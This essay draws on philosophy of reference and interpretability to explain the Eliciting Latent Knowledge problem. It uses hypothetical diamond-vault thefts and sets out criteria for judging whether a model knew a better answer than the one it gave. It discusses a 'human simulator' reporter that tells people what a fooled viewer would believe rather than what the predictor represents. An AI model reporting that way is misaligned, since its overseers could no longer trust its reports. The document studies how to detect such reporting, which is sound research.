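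The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in a later article also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position "anti-nominalism" because it divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones. Putnam called Lewis's favored classes "spooky". Lewis answered that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special.

If Lewis is right, the fooled viewer's beliefs are false, because an interpretation that counts glass as carbon is far too ineligible to be correct. Diamonds should also be more eligible than "whatever would convince a viewer that there is a diamond", which takes much longer to define in physical terms. But Lewis measures the length of a definition in physical terms, and the viewer's opinion may be easier to define than the diamond in the predictor's own variables. So his constraint may settle what the owner's question means without making a trained reporter any more likely to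 answer it correctly.

### Interpreting everything at once

Another reply is that words and internal states should be interpreted together rather than one at a time. Donald Davidson proposed a program of "radical interpretation" in 1973, in which the interpreter could use only behavior. Lewis answered with his own version the next year. As Chalmers describes it, Lewis imagines starting with only the facts about a man named Karl as a physical system, and having to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings together.

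This makes "the camera shows a diamond" look like a much better reading of *s* in the two-bit predictor than "the diamond is there". Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and stuck a picture of it over the lens, so *d* = 0 and *s* = 1. If *s* means "the diamond is there", the predictor represents a diamond that will vanish when someone wipes the lens, and its forecast for a scale under the pedestal will require another strange belief. All the forecasts make sense if *s* means "the camera shows a diamond".

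Coherence alone can't exclude Putnam's shifted interpretation, which changes what every word refers to but preserves every connection between sentences. Davidson's principle of charity, by which an interpreter should assume that a speaker is mostly right, is also risky because the interpreter has to judge what is right. An interpreter who has been fooled into thinking the diamond is safe would be too ready to read the predictor as agreeing.

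Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) considers an interpreter who knows everything and so can compare the predictor's beliefs with reality. Such an interpreter would have to perceive reality without describing it in any particular terms, and Demski finds it unclear what that would mean. He prefers to imagine one ordinary agent interpreting another. That agent can only compare the other's beliefs with its own, so it may call a belief false when its own belief is the wrong one.

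Chalmers describes a version of the project for neural networks, in which the interpreter knows the weights, the activations, the training history and relevant facts about the environment. Philosophical theories of what gives an internal state its content mostly rely on two principles. One is information, meaning what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions, possibly those of training. The other is use, meaning how the state affects later processing and behavior. Information works badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use is often compatible with several interpretations, so theories increasingly combine the two.

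His example is a network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read from its internal states whether a square held a black or a white tile. When researchers changed the pattern for a black tile to that for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The information in the states and the network's use of it therefore supported the same reading. In the vault case, the relevant correlations would be those across the predictor's whole training, including thefts that fool people, where *d* and a viewer's belief differ.

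Chalmers also separates a representation's content from the attitude the system takes to it. A system can represent that the diamond is in the vault as a fact, or merely as a supposition. A reporter could therefore be right about what "diamond" refers to and still give the wrong answer, if it mistook the predictor's representation of a fooled guard's belief for the predictor's own belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. They accept that language models may have no such states. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't track truth, pointing out that evolution selected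 people for reproduction and people still track truth in some areas.

These requirements rule out many bad candidates but may not rule out a representation of informed human opinion. Such a representation could be accurate on most subjects and fairly coherent and uniform across topics, and the predictor would use it to forecast what people do.

### The computation as the explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is only one right explanation, determined by how the network computes its output. The network does this through a definite series of steps over representations it has learned, and they call an idealized account of those steps the "ur-explanation". If they are right, the many circuits and formulas that pass the usual tests on a small XOR network are evidence that the tests are weak, not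 that the network has many true explanations.

An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be "explanatorily faithful", the states *s₁*, *s₂*, … that it predicts for each layer must also be close to the network's actual states *x₁*, *x₂*, … over a distribution *D*.

The test constrains the human simulator. If a reporter adds its own reasoning about what a viewer would conclude, that reasoning doesn't describe anything the predictor does, so an account of the predictor that included it would fail the test even if its outputs were perfect. The test helps less when the predictor has its own model of viewers, because those reasoning steps are then part of the predictor.

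It also doesn't supply labels. Two accounts of the two-bit predictor can list the same numbers at every step but differ on whether *d* or *s* stands for the diamond. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a representation to correspond appropriately to features of the input, and hence of the world, which leads back to information and use.

The correspondence can't simply be a step-by-step copy of events, either. Demski notes that a computer model of a hurricane can mirror the storm's causal structure, so that changing the air pressure in one place has similar effects in both. But a system that reasons can work backward from effects to causes, as when a predictor computes a clue first and then infers the earlier theft from it.

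People might also be unable to understand a unique ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize, and they concede that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

### When a model "knew" the better answer

Christiano and colleagues list seven informal criteria that together strongly suggest a model knew that another answer was better than the one it gave. They don't try to define meaning or knowledge, and a model might know something without meeting all seven criteria.

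In two hypothetical thefts, the reporter answers that the diamond is in the vault. In the first, the thief covers the lens with a picture that has a 90% chance of falling off by morning and revealing an empty pedestal. In the second, a perfect simulation permanently replaces everything the sensors record.

| Criterion | Picture over the lens | Everything simulated |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about a fact in the world, here and in training | yes | yes |
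| The two answers are very different | yes | yes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | yes | yes, in ordinary scenes |
| The AI understands how people talk about the fact, and would answer correctly where they can judge it, if that lowered its loss | assumed | assumed |
| The best output depends on the fact | yes | only in other scenes |
| Some computed feature robustly correlates with the fact, and this correlation causes lower loss | yes, *d* | only in other scenes |
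| On this input, that feature makes the output score much better than it would if the other answer were right | yes | no |

The last criterion can be checked with numbers. In the first theft, a good predictor gives a 90% chance that the morning footage will show an empty pedestal, and its average loss is about 0.47 bits. If the diamond had been behind the picture, the footage would have shown a diamond whether or not the picture fell, and the same forecast would have had a loss of about 3.3 bits. The forecast does well because the predictor represents the diamond as gone.

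In the second theft, the footage is the same wherever the diamond is, so the difference in loss is zero. That doesn't prove the predictor doesn't know about the theft, but the criteria no longer give a reason to say that it does. The owner might do better to ask whether the footage shows what is in the vault. If the camera had been working, the footage would have shown an empty pedestal, so a forecast of a safe diamond would have done badly.

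Even this depends on the choice of counterfactual. If the camera had been working, a careful thief might have stayed away, and the camera would then have shown a safe diamond. Christiano and colleagues mention only "some kind of counterfactual" and don't say how to choose it.

Christiano and colleagues' criterion does avoid one familiar problem with counterfactuals. Demski considers Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a long row and forecasts that the last one will fall. If someone had secretly held up the last domino, the predictor would still have expected it to fall, so on this reading of Nozick it didn't know that the domino would fall. Demski therefore prefers conditional probabilities. Christiano and colleagues instead ask whether the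 same forecast would have scored worse if the last domino had stayed up, and it would have.

They leave the final decision to human judgment and don't expect a formal definition until someone solves the whole problem. Human judgment has been enough so far because they use the criteria only to judge whether a proposed training method has failed. They have found clear failures of every method without having to argue about what the model "really" knew.

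### Clear cases and borderline ones

If the diamond is in a thief's pack and a piece of glass is on the pedestal, the diamond is gone under most of the skeptics' alternative interpretations. Quine's undetached diamond parts are gone too, and Putnam's shifted interpretation gives the same answer as the usual one. Only an interpretation built to make the viewer's mistakes true gives a different answer. Putnam can also reject the viewer's theory, because his argument defends only theories that would pass every test, and this one would fail a jeweler's test.

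The dispute matters in practice only if no possible investigation could reveal the theft. In that case, Lewis would still say the diamond was gone. On Putnam's view, it makes no sense to suppose that a theory could pass every possible test and be false in this way.

Lewis does accept moderate indeterminacy, in which a few similar candidates fit a word about equally well, and he cites the argument that Newton's word "mass" was like this. He even allows that Quine's rabbit parts may be only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. But he rejects radical indeterminacy, in which almost any referent will do.

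A network's internal states can be indeterminate too. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but didn't name it when given the words "Rome has a tower called". It seems wrong to say either that this model represents the tower as being in Rome or that it doesn't. A predictor's representation of the diamond could likewise support some forecasts and not others.

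Christiano and colleagues restrict their aim to questions that already mean something to people and that anyone who understood the situation could answer unambiguously. If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, they don't require an answer to whether it is really a strawberry, but it would be wrong to say that it grew on a plant. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece with identical parts, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

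Their hardest example is a concept that doesn't describe anything real. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern people use the word for. If a terrorist instead got the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should say that miasma was not present, even though the pattern looks the same.

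This restriction leaves some strange events unreported. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation if tiny machines in Bob's brain made him choose 7 as a random number. But if such machines made him name Paris as the capital of France, it would be wrong to answer that he had learned it in school. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to the unambiguous questions are enough for safety, because if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.
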